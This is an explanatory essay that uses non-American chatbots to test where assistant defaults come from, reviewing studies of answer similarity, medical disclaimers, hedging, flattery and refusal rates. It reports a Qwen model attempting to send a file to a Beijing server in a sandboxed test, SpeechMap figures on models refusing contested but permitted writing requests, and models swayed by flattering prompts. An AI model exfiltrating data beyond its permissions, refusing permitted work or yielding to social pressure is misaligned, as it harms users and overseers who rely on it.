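# Chinese, French and other non-American chatbots as evidence on where assistant defaults come from

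## The comparison and the explanations it is meant to separate

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen hedge, remind users that a chatbot is not a doctor, and refuse some requests. Their answers to moral and political questions also lean in measurable directions. These behaviors are defaults, meaning what a model does when neither the user nor the deployer (the company that builds a product on the model) has told it how to behave. There are two competing explanations for where defaults come from. The commercial explanation is that they follow from companies' need for a product that won't embarrass them or expose them to liability. The American-opinion explanation is that they are the political and moral opinions of Americans, or of one American party or class, which entered the models because Americans built them.

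When nearly all strong models came from the United States, every observation fitted both explanations. Strong models now also come from China, France, Canada and South Korea, and *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese models with ten American ones. Such comparisons look like a test of the two explanations. If the non-American models share the manner of American assistants but differ in their politics, that supports the commercial explanation. Several other things could produce the same pattern, however, and they limit how much support it gives.

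### Manner and position in one answer

Suppose someone asks an American, a Chinese and a French model whether it is wrong to move an ageing parent into a nursing home, a question that is harmless but contested. The replies below are invented so that their parts are easy to tell apart.

The American model replies that this is a deeply personal decision with no single right answer, and that a good home may give the parent better care than the family can. It ends by saying that it is not a medical professional and suggesting talking to the parent's doctor. The Chinese model opens with the same sentence and closes with the same disclaimer, but otherwise treats care at home as a duty that a child may give up only when illness leaves no choice. The French model replies, "No. What would be wrong is to stop visiting."

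Manner covers a reply's hedges (words such as "may" that weaken a claim), disclaimers (explicit statements of the model's limits), balance, tone and layout. Position is the view that is left when these are removed. The American and Chinese replies share a manner but differ in position. The American and French replies agree that the move is permissible but have nothing in common in manner. A researcher who counted hedges would therefore correctly find the American model closer to the Chinese one, and one who scored verdicts would correctly find it closer to the French one.

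Position and manner can be hard to separate in real answers. "There is no single right answer" softens a reply, but it also asserts that the matter is open, which many people would deny. The two can also be easy to distinguish where one would not expect it. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the evaluation company Vals AI, asked GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, whether China violates human rights. The reply began with "Yes" and added that the violations were "extensively documented by the United Nations" and other bodies. The "Yes" gives the position. The appeal to outside authorities is manner, and an American assistant might have made it in the same way.

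The distinction between manner and position also affects average scores. Ozerov scored responses from −1 to +1 for how far they leaned towards the Chinese government, and a mixed answer always scored zero. Suppose a model leans by 0.6 whenever it takes a side, and gives a balanced answer half the time. Its average is 0.3, the same as that of a model that always takes a side but leans half as far. The average therefore doesn't show whether a model leans less or gives balanced answers more often. Refusals cause a similar problem, and readers of Ozerov's chart can choose whether to count a non-answer as 0, count it as +1 or exclude it.

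### Where a default can enter

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set by training. In pretraining, the first stage, a program feeds the model an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each next word, or fragment of a word, that occurs in the text. The model thus becomes more likely to produce opinions that are common in the text. Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, that about half the text on the internet is in English. Pretraining contributes less to an assistant's manner, such as its habit of ending answers by recommending a doctor, because few web pages are written that way. However, the web now includes text written by chatbots, so models can also learn that manner in pretraining.

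Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model on example answers to sample requests. Then they collect comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. They fit a scoring system to those choices and adjust the model's weights to favour answers that score well. This process can produce habits of manner that nobody intended. Suppose raters give a confident right answer 1 point, a confident wrong one −5, and a hedged answer 0.5 whether or not it is right. A confident answer that is right with probability p then earns p − 5(1 − p) on average, which beats 0.5 only if p is above roughly 0.92. A model that is right nine times in ten will therefore learn to hedge. This result depends on how much the raters dislike confident errors, not on their nationality.

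Next is the system prompt, text that the deployer places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Ozerov added a system prompt stating that the model was working inside a company in a given country. Some models then answered more favourably to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. A hosted product may also have a filter, a separate program that reads the user's message or the model's reply and can block or replace it. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) count all of these, from the choice of training text to the guardrails, among the human decisions that can give a model an ideology, whether or not anyone intends it.

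The app and the downloaded weights of one model can behave differently. Anyone who downloads and runs an open-weight model gets the results of pretraining and post-training, but not the company's system prompt or filter. If the app declines a question that the weights alone answer, the refusal came from outside the model. A company that runs its own app is its own deployer, so whatever its system prompt asks for is an instruction and not, strictly speaking, a default. Running the weights with an empty system prompt comes closest to showing the defaults. But the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are available only as hosted services, so a study that compares downloaded Chinese weights with hosted American models may be comparing the effects of training alone with the combined effects of training, a system prompt and a filter.

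Even a model's name doesn't reliably identify what a researcher has tested. DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September all requests for its V4-Pro model would go to the newer V4.1-Flash, so a test of "V4-Pro" over the company's interface after that date was a test of V4.1-Flash. Mistral put its Large 4 model into public preview in October 2026 and released the weights later that month, after three more weeks of training. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the extra training raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence. A researcher would have to check whether it also changed the model's hedging or its politics.

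### The labs

Four American companies supply most of the American models in the comparison. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Ozerov's tests of October 2026 covered its GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic makes Claude, and Ozerov tested Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Both companies have since released successors to these models. Google opened its flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, to consumers, developers and businesses on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, makes Grok. It released Grok 4.6 in August (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026), and Ozerov tested Grok 4.7.

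Among the Chinese companies, the retail and cloud group Alibaba makes Qwen. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, came out on 16 November 2026 and, unlike earlier Qwen flagships, has closed weights. DeepSeek became famous in early 2025 for training a leading model at a fraction of American costs. Its current model is V4.1-Flash, which it updated in October under the label 1017. TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026) describes the changes. Moonshot makes Kimi, and the latest version reached its paid interface on 23 October. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, tried it that day, when Moonshot was promising the weights for early November. Z.AI, the international brand of the Beijing company Zhipu, makes the GLM models. GLM-5.4 opened to subscribers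 of its coding service on 23 November, and access through the general interface is to follow a safety assessment. Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reports that Zhipu also plans to release the weights.

Mistral, based in Paris, is the only French company that appears regularly in these comparisons. Its flagship is Large 4, a one-trillion-parameter model. The comparisons occasionally include Command A Plus from the Canadian company Cohere, South Korea's Solar Pro 4 and Germany's Kolibri-1, and some older studies include Baidu's Ernie and Meta's Llama.

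### Five explanations, and a reason for difference

The commercial explanation attributes assistant defaults to the seller's interests. An assistant talks to millions of people under its maker's name, so one scandalous answer can do the company more harm than a thousand dull ones, and adding a disclaimer takes little effort. This reasoning applies in Hangzhou as well as in San Francisco. Stan's report on Qwen4-Max contains a small example. In October, Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. The next month, Alibaba launched its new flagship and described its safety measures, including training to reduce chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Stan presents the changes as following scrutiny of earlier models. This sequence is consistent with a company trying to reassure foreign customers, though Alibaba may well have planned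 the work before Cohere's statement.

According to the American-opinion explanation, a model takes on the views of the people who write its example answers, decide which of two answers is better, and decide what counts as harm. If those people are Americans, or more narrowly the staff of Californian technology companies, the model will share their views. The simple form of this explanation predicts that a lab with different people will produce a model with different views.

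Chatbots from different countries may also share views because they train on English-language text from the web. A Chinese lab that needs as much text as it can get will train on a great deal of English, and its model will pick up English speakers' opinions whatever the lab's staff believe. This would explain shared values but hardly shared disclaimers.

A shared training method would explain the disclaimers. Labs everywhere post-train models in broadly the same way, on example answers and comparisons between answers, and many have adopted the aim, set out by American researchers, that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Haslett and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on harmlessness may also give models a moral view, because a model that has learned to avoid harm will also agree strongly with survey statements about protecting people from harm.

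The last of the five explanations is copying through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek did this with GPT models. A model trained this way could pick up the other model's phrasing and opinions together, without anyone at the lab having chosen either.

All five causes can make models alike, and one of them, American opinion, also predicts that models will differ where the staff are not American. State rules are a separate cause of difference. China requires its models to embody socialist values, and one would expect such a rule to affect answers on home-state politics, meaning questions on which the government of the developer's country has an official line.

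The table shows what each cause predicts for models from outside the United States. "Alike" means they resemble American models. "Party politics" means questions that divide parties within a democracy, such as taxation or abortion. The bottom row marks the overlaps.

| Cause | Manner | Refusals | Moral values | Party politics | Home-state politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Alike | Alike where an answer could bring harm or scandal | Follow the main market | Alike: no side taken | Different: each company avoids offending its own government |
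| American opinion | No clear prediction | Different where they express a moral view | Different | Different | Different |
| English-language text | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Alike | Alike: the same lean | Alike, at least in English |
| Shared training method | Alike | Alike | Alike on harm, open on the rest | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Copying | Alike | Alike | Alike | Alike: the same lean | Alike, unless later training removes it |
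| State rules | No clear prediction | Different on regulated topics | Different if the rules reach that far | No clear prediction | Different |
| Same prediction from | Commercial, shared method, copying | Commercial, shared method, copying | English text, copying; on harm, also shared method | English text, copying | Commercial, American opinion, state rules |

The column for manner only partly separates the explanations. A shared manner was supposed to favour the commercial explanation, and it does somewhat favour it over American opinion, but not over a shared method or copying, since either would also produce a shared manner. The home-state column is hardly better. A Chinese model might give Beijing's line on Taiwan because its makers believe it, because the law requires it, or because the company wants to stay in business.

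Party politics is the best topic for telling the causes apart. A company that wants to avoid controversy has a motive to keep its model from taking sides, but no obvious motive to give it a consistent lean, especially one half its customers dislike. If models from several countries lean the same way on taxation and abortion, commercial caution alone will not explain it.

The explanations are also of two kinds, which the table does not show. Commercial motive and American opinion are possible sources of a default, while English text, a common method and copying are ways a default can spread from one lab to another. Haslett and colleagues point out that if student models get their values from teacher models through distillation, one still has to explain why the teachers had those values. So the finding that Chinese models answer moral surveys much as Americans do does not rule out American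 opinion as the source. It counts against the simple version, in which a lab's own staff supply the views, but American views could still have reached Chinese models through web text or copied answers.

### Country of origin as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, circumstances rather than a researcher vary the supposed cause. The classic case is the physician John Snow's study of cholera in London in 1854. Two companies piped water to the same streets south of the Thames, one from a stretch of river full of sewage and the other from upstream, and Snow compared cholera deaths among their customers. The inference was good because the water differed, both companies served rich and poor households, and there were a great many households. Such a comparison needs a supposed cause that varies, other causes that do not vary with it, and cases that are independent of one another.

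The comparison can test an explanation only if the supposed cause varies between labs. The influence of American opinion varies in part, because the staff in Hangzhou and Paris are different people from the staff in San Francisco but train their models on much of the same English text. The commercial motive barely varies, because nearly every lab in the comparison sells an assistant. The commercial explanation predicts agreement among sellers, but a more telling contrast would be with a model whose makers had nothing to sell. Buyl and colleagues included a model close to this description among their 19, Teuken, from the German research project OpenGPT-X. Its makers designed it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do, and it was a clear outlier in French and Spanish. But it was also by far the smallest European model in the panel, at seven billion parameters, so we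 cannot tell whether its non-commercial origin, its design or its size made it unusual.

Other causes vary with country as well. Chinese labs work under Chinese rules, probably train on more Chinese text, and have released the weights of more of their best models. The language of the test can also vary with country. Buyl and colleagues found that answers differed both with the region that produced a model and with the language of the question. When they compared Chinese models questioned in Chinese with American models questioned in English, they measured both effects together, as they acknowledge. Asking every model in the same language mostly removes this problem, though a lab may still have tuned its model more carefully in one language than in another.

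Differences in ability confound comparisons of Chinese and American models less than they once did. When Chinese models were much weaker, a difference in caution might have been only a difference in ability. On the day Kimi K3.1 Pro was released, Willison noted that the testing company Artificial Analysis had scored it at 55, against 53 for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. The ability gap remains a concern for comparisons from 2024, such as that of Buyl and colleagues.

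Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Labs read each other's papers, and they may train on each other's outputs. Some models are plainly derived from others. Ozerov tested versions of Qwen that other developers had trained further to reduce their lean towards Beijing, and found that the original lean could still appear. Anthropologists have known about this problem since 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a statistical comparison of marriage customs across several hundred societies and Francis Galton asked how many of them had borrowed the customs from their neighbours. Ten societies that took a custom from one source count as one piece of evidence, and the same might be true of ten chatbots with the same disclaimer.

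### A model of country and lab

A simple statistical model shows how much a comparison of countries can bear. Suppose each model gets a score on some default, say the percentage of its answers that contain a disclaimer. Then

score = overall mean + country effect + lab effect + error.

The overall mean is what all models have in common. The country effect is how far models from one country are above or below that mean, and the lab effect is how far one company's models differ from others from the same country. Error covers the rest, such as variation due to the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers.

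Asking more questions reduces the measurement error for each lab, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few labs. Suppose labs within a country typically differ from their national average by 10 points (a standard deviation of 10), and a researcher has five labs from each of two countries and unlimited questions. The standard error of the difference between the countries is √(100/5 + 100/5), about 6.3 points, so a gap of less than 12 or 13 points could easily be due to chance in which companies happen to exist. With one French lab against five American ones, the standard error is √(100 + 100/5), about 11 points. If Mistral is the only French lab in the data, no number of questions can separate the effect of being French from the effect of being Mistral.

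Published studies cover few countries, often with only one model from each. Of the 25 models in Ozerov's main chart, eleven are American and ten Chinese, while France, Canada, Germany and South Korea have one each. Buyl and colleagues covered eight countries, four of them with a single model. Haslett and colleagues covered two countries and, by their own list, ten companies. They compared each of twenty models with each of 1,032 people who had answered a moral questionnaire, for a total of more than 20,000 pairs. They estimated the effect of a match between a person's nationality and a model's country at 0.004, with a standard error of 0.001. The standard error is small because there are so many pairs. The estimate is precise for these twenty models, but the standard error does not account for how different the result might have been with another ten companies.

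Two countries give only one contrast. China and the United States differ in law, language, customers and public opinion, and any one of these differences could fully account for a gap between their models. Six countries give five independent contrasts, which would be enough to start separating the possible causes if most of those countries had several labs.

Copying from American models shrinks the observed gap between Chinese and American chatbots. Suppose a share k of a Chinese lab's score comes from American models and the remaining 1 − k is the lab's own. The observed gap is then 1 − k times the gap that would have existed without copying. If k is one half, a true difference of 20 points shows up as 10, which is within the margin of error for a comparison with five labs on each side. Nobody outside the labs knows k, and it may be larger for phrasing than for politics.

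The most serious limit of comparing countries is that it can't explain behavior all the assistants share. If every lab's assistant hedges, the hedging is part of the overall mean, and differences between countries don't show what caused it. Comparisons within a single model can help. When a lab publishes its weights from both before and after post-training, a researcher can give the two versions the same questions and subtract one score from the other. This removes whatever the lab's country contributed through the pretraining text and leaves the effect of post-training.

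## Hedging, disclaimers and manner of writing across labs

Researchers have studied the similarity of whole answers from different chatbots far more than they have counted hedges. The evidence on disclaimers is good but comes only from medicine. Whether models from different countries write alike depends on which of these features is compared.

### Similarity between whole answers

The usual method starts by sending one prompt to several models many times. A separate program then turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings come out close together. Treat each list as an arrow. The similarity of two answers a and b is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

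cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of arrow a. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the prompt asks for a metaphor about time. The first number measures how much an answer is about time, the second how much it is about rivers, and the third how much it is about thieves. An answer that compares time to a river gets (0.8, 0.6, 0), and one that compares time to a thief gets (0.8, 0, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Two river answers have a cosine of 1. If model A gives the river answer twice and model B gives each answer once, the four pairs that take one answer from each model score 1, 1, 0.64 and 0.64, which average 0.82. Averaging such figures over many prompts gives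 the similarity of the two models.

The river and the thief have only their subject, time, in common, but that is enough to bring the arrows fairly close, with a score of 0.64.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, applied this method to 100 open-ended prompts from real users, with 50 answers per prompt from each model. They tested more than 70 models and discussed 25 in detail. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, so it resembled an American model about as closely as it resembled another Chinese one. Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked for a short description of a range of slim iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that labs may share sources of data, or that text written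 by models may have got into the training data, but they did not test either idea.

Jiang and colleagues compared figures such as 0.81 with the scores of paired answers to unrelated prompts, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that any writer who keeps to the topic will score above that baseline. They obtained the original answers of 43 open-weight models and looked at pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, like the river and the thief. They sorted the answers by idea in two ways, first by clustering their embeddings and second by having Claude Fable 5 label each answer's main idea from its text. The median similarity of pairs with different ideas was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second. Of these pairs, 32% and 20% respectively scored above 0.8, which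 the original study had treated as a mark of convergence.

Part of the effect remains, since pairs in the original study exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs did. But that comparison uses pairs of answers from the same model. Only a rough comparison is possible for models from different labs. In that comparison, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o are about 0.1 above the level for different ideas, while the least similar models, at 0.71, are no higher than that level.

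Models also remain partly distinguishable. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight different models on average. The number would be one if each model's answers were unlike any other model's, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the answers did not depend on which model wrote them.

A more basic problem is that a model's house style adds almost nothing to the similarity score when topics differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers to unrelated prompts score 0.111 when they come from the same model and 0.109 when they come from different models. Style might add more when the topic is the same, but separating style from topic would take a set of human answers. They tried to collect some for three prompts but gave up on the results because they suspected that most of the paid volunteers had submitted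 text from a language model.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with an existing collection of answers written by volunteers. The collection contained 390 prompts in 13 languages, with about three human answers to each. The study put the same prompts to 23 open-weight models from five families: Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3, the American OLMo 2, the Canadian Aya Expanse and Mistral's models. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from two different models and 0.657 for answers from two different people. Every pairing of families scored above the human figure, with the lowest at 0.717, so the answers from Mistral's models resembled those from Qwen and Gemma more than the volunteers' answers resembled one another.

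This is the best evidence that models from several countries share something that people do not. But the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', and longer answers to the same question may overlap more. Davey and colleagues found that length did not explain the similarity of answers from a single model, but they did not test this for pairs of different models. In Basque, however, the human answers were more alike than the models' answers.

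The families also differed in how much their answers varied, but not by country of origin. The French Mistral and the American OLMo gave the most varied answers. Davey and colleagues guess that the developers of these two steered them less heavily in post-training. Aya's answers were less varied in most languages, as were Qwen's in Chinese.

### Disclaimers in medical answers

Disclaimers are easier to count than style. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 a set of 500 medical questions that people commonly search for online, repeating each question three times. They then searched the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional. These disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from 2022 models, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models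 and 0.97% from 2025 models.

The first and last figures come from very few models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only one from 2022. The 2025 figure is an average of four American models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never added a disclaimer, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet added one to 1.8% of its answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.1%. The study also included three DeepSeek models from 2024, but the written results give individual rates only for American models. Those rates varied widely even within a year. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 2.5%.

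Only statements of the model's limits counted as disclaimers, so "I am not a doctor" counted but "please see your doctor" did not. An assistant that told every user to see a doctor could therefore still score zero.

Even with these reservations, the fall is large, and it is some evidence against tracing disclaimers to American opinion. It is hard to name a moral or political opinion that changed so much among Americans between 2022 and 2025, whereas a company can change its product or training method in a few months. In a parallel test with medical images, Sharma and colleagues found that models with more accurate diagnoses added fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Companies may have dropped the warnings as they grew less afraid of errors. But newer models were also more accurate, so the correlation can't separate growing confidence from a change of fashion. Because disclaimers became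 so much less common, any claim that assistants add them should include a date.

It also has to specify the subject and the lab, as a much larger audit from November 2026 shows. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, tested 41 models from eight developers on 19 short case descriptions, most of them of mental health conditions. Each description came in three versions, as if from a clinician, a relative and the patient. The researchers used no system prompt and collected 35,055 answers. They used a language model to record whether each answer disclaimed medical competence and whether it advised seeing a professional, and checked its judgments against those of human coders. Overall, 11% of answers contained the disclaimer and 85% advised seeing a professional.

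The table gives the lowest and highest rate among each developer's models when the patient was asking.

| Developer | Country | Models | Answers with a not-a-doctor disclaimer | Answers advising a professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 9 | 0–5% | 86–99% |
| OpenAI | United States | 8 | 0–12% | 94–100% |
| Google | United States | 7 | 1–62% | 93–99% |
| xAI | United States | 3 | 40–56% | 98–100% |
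| Alibaba | China | 5 | 2–91% | 95–100% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2 | 24–28% | 98–99% |
| Moonshot | China | 2 | 1–27% | 95–99% |
| Mistral | France | 5 | 1–2% | 62–96% |

The disclaimer rate depends more on the lab than on the country. It averages about 18% for the four American companies and 24% for the three Chinese ones, when each company's models are averaged first. The American companies differ so much that the standard error of this 6-point gap is about 12 points. Mistral's rates are similar to Anthropic's. Chinese assistants appear to disclaim more than American ones if only DeepSeek and Claude are compared, but less if only Kimi and Grok are.

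Disclaimer rates have also fallen at some labs. Moonshot's fell from 27% in Kimi K2.6 to 1% in K3, Alibaba's from 91% in Qwen 3.5 Plus to 51% in 3.7 Plus and 4% in 3.8 Max, and Google's from 62% in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1% in 3.7 Flash. These comparisons mix models of different sizes, and Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern by family or generation. Still, some Chinese labs seem to have been dropping the disclaimer much as American labs did, perhaps a little later. The overall rate of 11% doesn't show that disclaimers have returned since 2025, because the two studies used different questions and mental health was already one of the two categories with the most disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' study.

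Advice to see a professional is much more uniform. It appeared in 95% of answers to patients or relatives and 66% of answers to clinicians. The true levels may be lower, since in a sample of answers the human coders found such advice in 74% and the language model in 85%. Two French models, Mistral Small 4 (62%) and Mistral Medium 3.5 (76%), gave it to patients least often. Mistral's three other models reached 96%, so this is not a consistent French pattern either.

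Almost all models drop the disclaimers when the questions are easier. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 low-risk medical questions, such as ones about the age limits for the HPV vaccine, and varied their wording to make 4,320 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. They scored the density of disclaimers from 1, the lowest, to 5. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.3 all averaged between 1.001 and 1.002. Flathers and colleagues also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found the disclaimer in 28% of its answers to patients. The Chinese model thus disclaims much more often when someone describes their own illness than when asked a low-risk question. Either caution about liability or training on examples in which people reserved their warnings for personal cases would produce that difference.

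### Counting hedges

The simplest way to measure hedging is to count the words in an answer that appear on a list of hedge words, then divide by the answer's total word count. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) used four separate lists: words of possibility (such as "might", "may" and "could"), expressions of doubt (such as "I think" and "unclear"), contrasts ("however", "although") and limits of scope ("usually", "depends"). Keeping the lists separate matters because "however" can introduce a firm objection as easily as it can soften a claim.

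Counting hedging words from a list ignores context. The sentence "Guests may park here, and the old lot could hold fifty cars" has two matches but expresses no doubt, since "may" gives permission and "could" describes capacity. Henselmans and colleagues therefore treat their count of possibility words as an upper limit on real hedging. A sentence can also express a great deal of doubt without any matches, as in "Specialists are divided, and nobody has settled the question." Word counts can thus distort comparisons between labs if one lab's models give more practical instructions, full of harmless uses of "may" and "can", while another's discuss the state of the evidence.

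van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used a shorter list of words that seldom have a second meaning. They subtracted markers of uncertainty, such as "perhaps" and "seems", from markers of confidence, such as "clearly" and "definitely", and expressed the difference per 100 words. This avoids most of the trouble with "may" and "could". On the other hand, an answer with three of each kind gets the same score as an answer with none, though a reader would hardly find them alike.

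A language model can also identify hedges, taking context into account. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) has a model extract every expression of confidence that could be moved to a sentence on another subject, except phrases that mention historical records or a knowledge base. The count would therefore leave out "According to the records I have." A study without that exclusion would include it, so the two totals would not be comparable.

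*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) distinguishes markers of genuine uncertainty from performed hesitation. Performed hesitation was about twice as dense in text from language models (0.114) as in text by human experts (0.057) or non-experts (0.058). This supports the common impression that chatbots hedge out of habit, but the figure pools the models, so it doesn't show whether labs differ.

There is little direct evidence on whether hedging differs by country. In the closest study, Henselmans and colleagues asked nine models to judge 200 moral dilemmas, questioned each model critically about its argument, and counted the hedges in its replies. The models included DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Mistral Large. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 10.6 words of possibility per 1,000 words, compared with 9.0 for the other eight models combined, and expressed doubt in the first person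 in 34.8% of its replies, compared with 17.4%. Those eight were four Chinese models, one French and three American, so the combined figures don't show how the countries compare.

The same study reports one measure separately for each model, a rating from 0 to 1 of how well it held to its position under questioning. Two language models acted as judges. Low ratings mostly meant that the model had qualified its claims, and rarely that it had contradicted itself. The four Chinese models scored between 0.81 and 0.91. Among the American models tested in the same way, GPT-5.4 scored 0.90 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.91, but Claude scored 0.53. Mistral Large scored 0.72 under a somewhat different procedure. Claude was one of the judges, but the other, GPT-5.4, found Claude insufficient about as often as Claude did. On these figures, the American models differ more from one another than the typical American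 model differs from the Chinese ones, much as they do in their use of disclaimers.

Flathers and colleagues plan to release all the models' answers from the medical audit when they publish, which may soon provide better figures. Anyone could then count hedges in 41 models' replies to identical mental health questions, asked without a system prompt.

### Balance and flattery

A model may also soften an answer by declining to take sides or by telling users what they want to hear. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva studied this indirectly, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They gave the posts to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5, then added a sentence meant to sway the verdict, such as one saying that everyone the writer had talked to approved.

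Such sentences changed 12.1% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, 10.7% of Claude's, 10.6% of DeepSeek's and 10.0% of Qwen's. Without any added sentence, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times running in 96.1% of cases and DeepSeek in only 86.6%, so chance probably accounts for more of DeepSeek's changes than of GPT-4.1's. The models became slightly more likely to blame writers who insisted that they had done nothing wrong, so they were not simply agreeing with the writers.

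Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's test without instructions is more relevant to defaults. In their main test, the prompt told the models to choose a verdict from a list. They also sent a smaller set of posts with no instructions and used a classifier to infer the verdict in each reply. Blame for the writer alone fell from 38.2% of verdicts to 9.2%, and many replies offered sympathy and practical advice without judging anyone. The implied verdict differed from the instructed one in 47% of cases for GPT-4.1, 53% for Claude, 51% for DeepSeek and 69% for Qwen. The classifier labelled too many replies as having no verdict, which will have exaggerated the change. Even so, both American and Chinese models were gentler when they weren't asked to judge, and Qwen, a Chinese model, changed the most.

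## Refusals of contested requests

SpeechMap, a public project that has tested 269 models, found large differences in which contested requests they decline. Some models carry out fewer than a third of its requests and others nearly all of them, with models from two American companies near opposite ends of that range. These differences are not what we would expect if caution came with selling an assistant, because companies in San Francisco, Hangzhou and Paris should then build assistants that decline roughly the same requests.

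### How SpeechMap counts refusals

SpeechMap, which a developer launched in April 2025 and runs with volunteers and donations, gives every model the same requests to compose contentious speech. dev.ua's *Developer creates test to “assess freedom of speech” in AI chatbots* (2025) lists political criticism, civil rights and protest among its subjects. One request is for a passionate speech in favour of permanently taking the vote away from felons. Because the user chooses the position, the test measures whether a model will write in support of it, not whether the model agrees.

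A second language model, the judge, then marks each answer as complete, evasive or denied. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is a denial. Writing an even-handed essay on felons' voting rights instead of the speech would be evasive. The compliance rate is the share of answers marked complete, and the other two marks count as refusals. By spring 2026 the project held about 569,000 answers, a little over 2,100 per model. The judge had marked 64% complete, 28% denied and 7% evasive.

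That spring the project replaced its judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, mainly to cut the cost of judging a model from $9.91 to $0.66. Before switching, SpeechMap tested several candidates on a set of answers drawn equally from each category, and most of them agreed with GPT-4o slightly less than 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement was over evasive answers. Some models refuse outright and then write exactly what the user wanted, and judges classify these answers differently.

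When Grok re-marked the whole archive, about 5% of the verdicts changed. Some 11,100 answers went from complete to evasive and 9,600 went the other way, so the overall compliance rate hardly changed, but individual models' scores changed more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 34.9% to 29.0% and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus rose from 76.0% to 80.4%, which widened the gap between them from 41 points to 51, though the answers were the same. The new judge doesn't seem to have favoured xAI, since no Grok model is among the ten that gained most. But a five-point difference between two labs could easily come from the choice of judge.

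### Scores by model and by lab

Under the old judge, Mistral Large 3 scored 98.1% and Grok 4 scored 98.0%. Under the new judge, Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 80.4% and Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 81.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 29.0%, or 35.8% when it reasoned before answering. The scores date from between December 2025, when Mistral released Large 3, and spring 2026. All four companies have since released newer models, so the scores are better evidence of how far labs can differ than of what their current assistants do.

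SpeechMap also ranks labs by a six-month moving average that gives the newest releases the most weight. In the first ranking, xAI came first, Mistral second and Google seventh, with OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th out of 19. By spring 2026 Mistral had overtaken xAI and Google had risen to third. Moonshot was 12th, between two American organisations, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI. Alibaba was 19th and Anthropic 20th.

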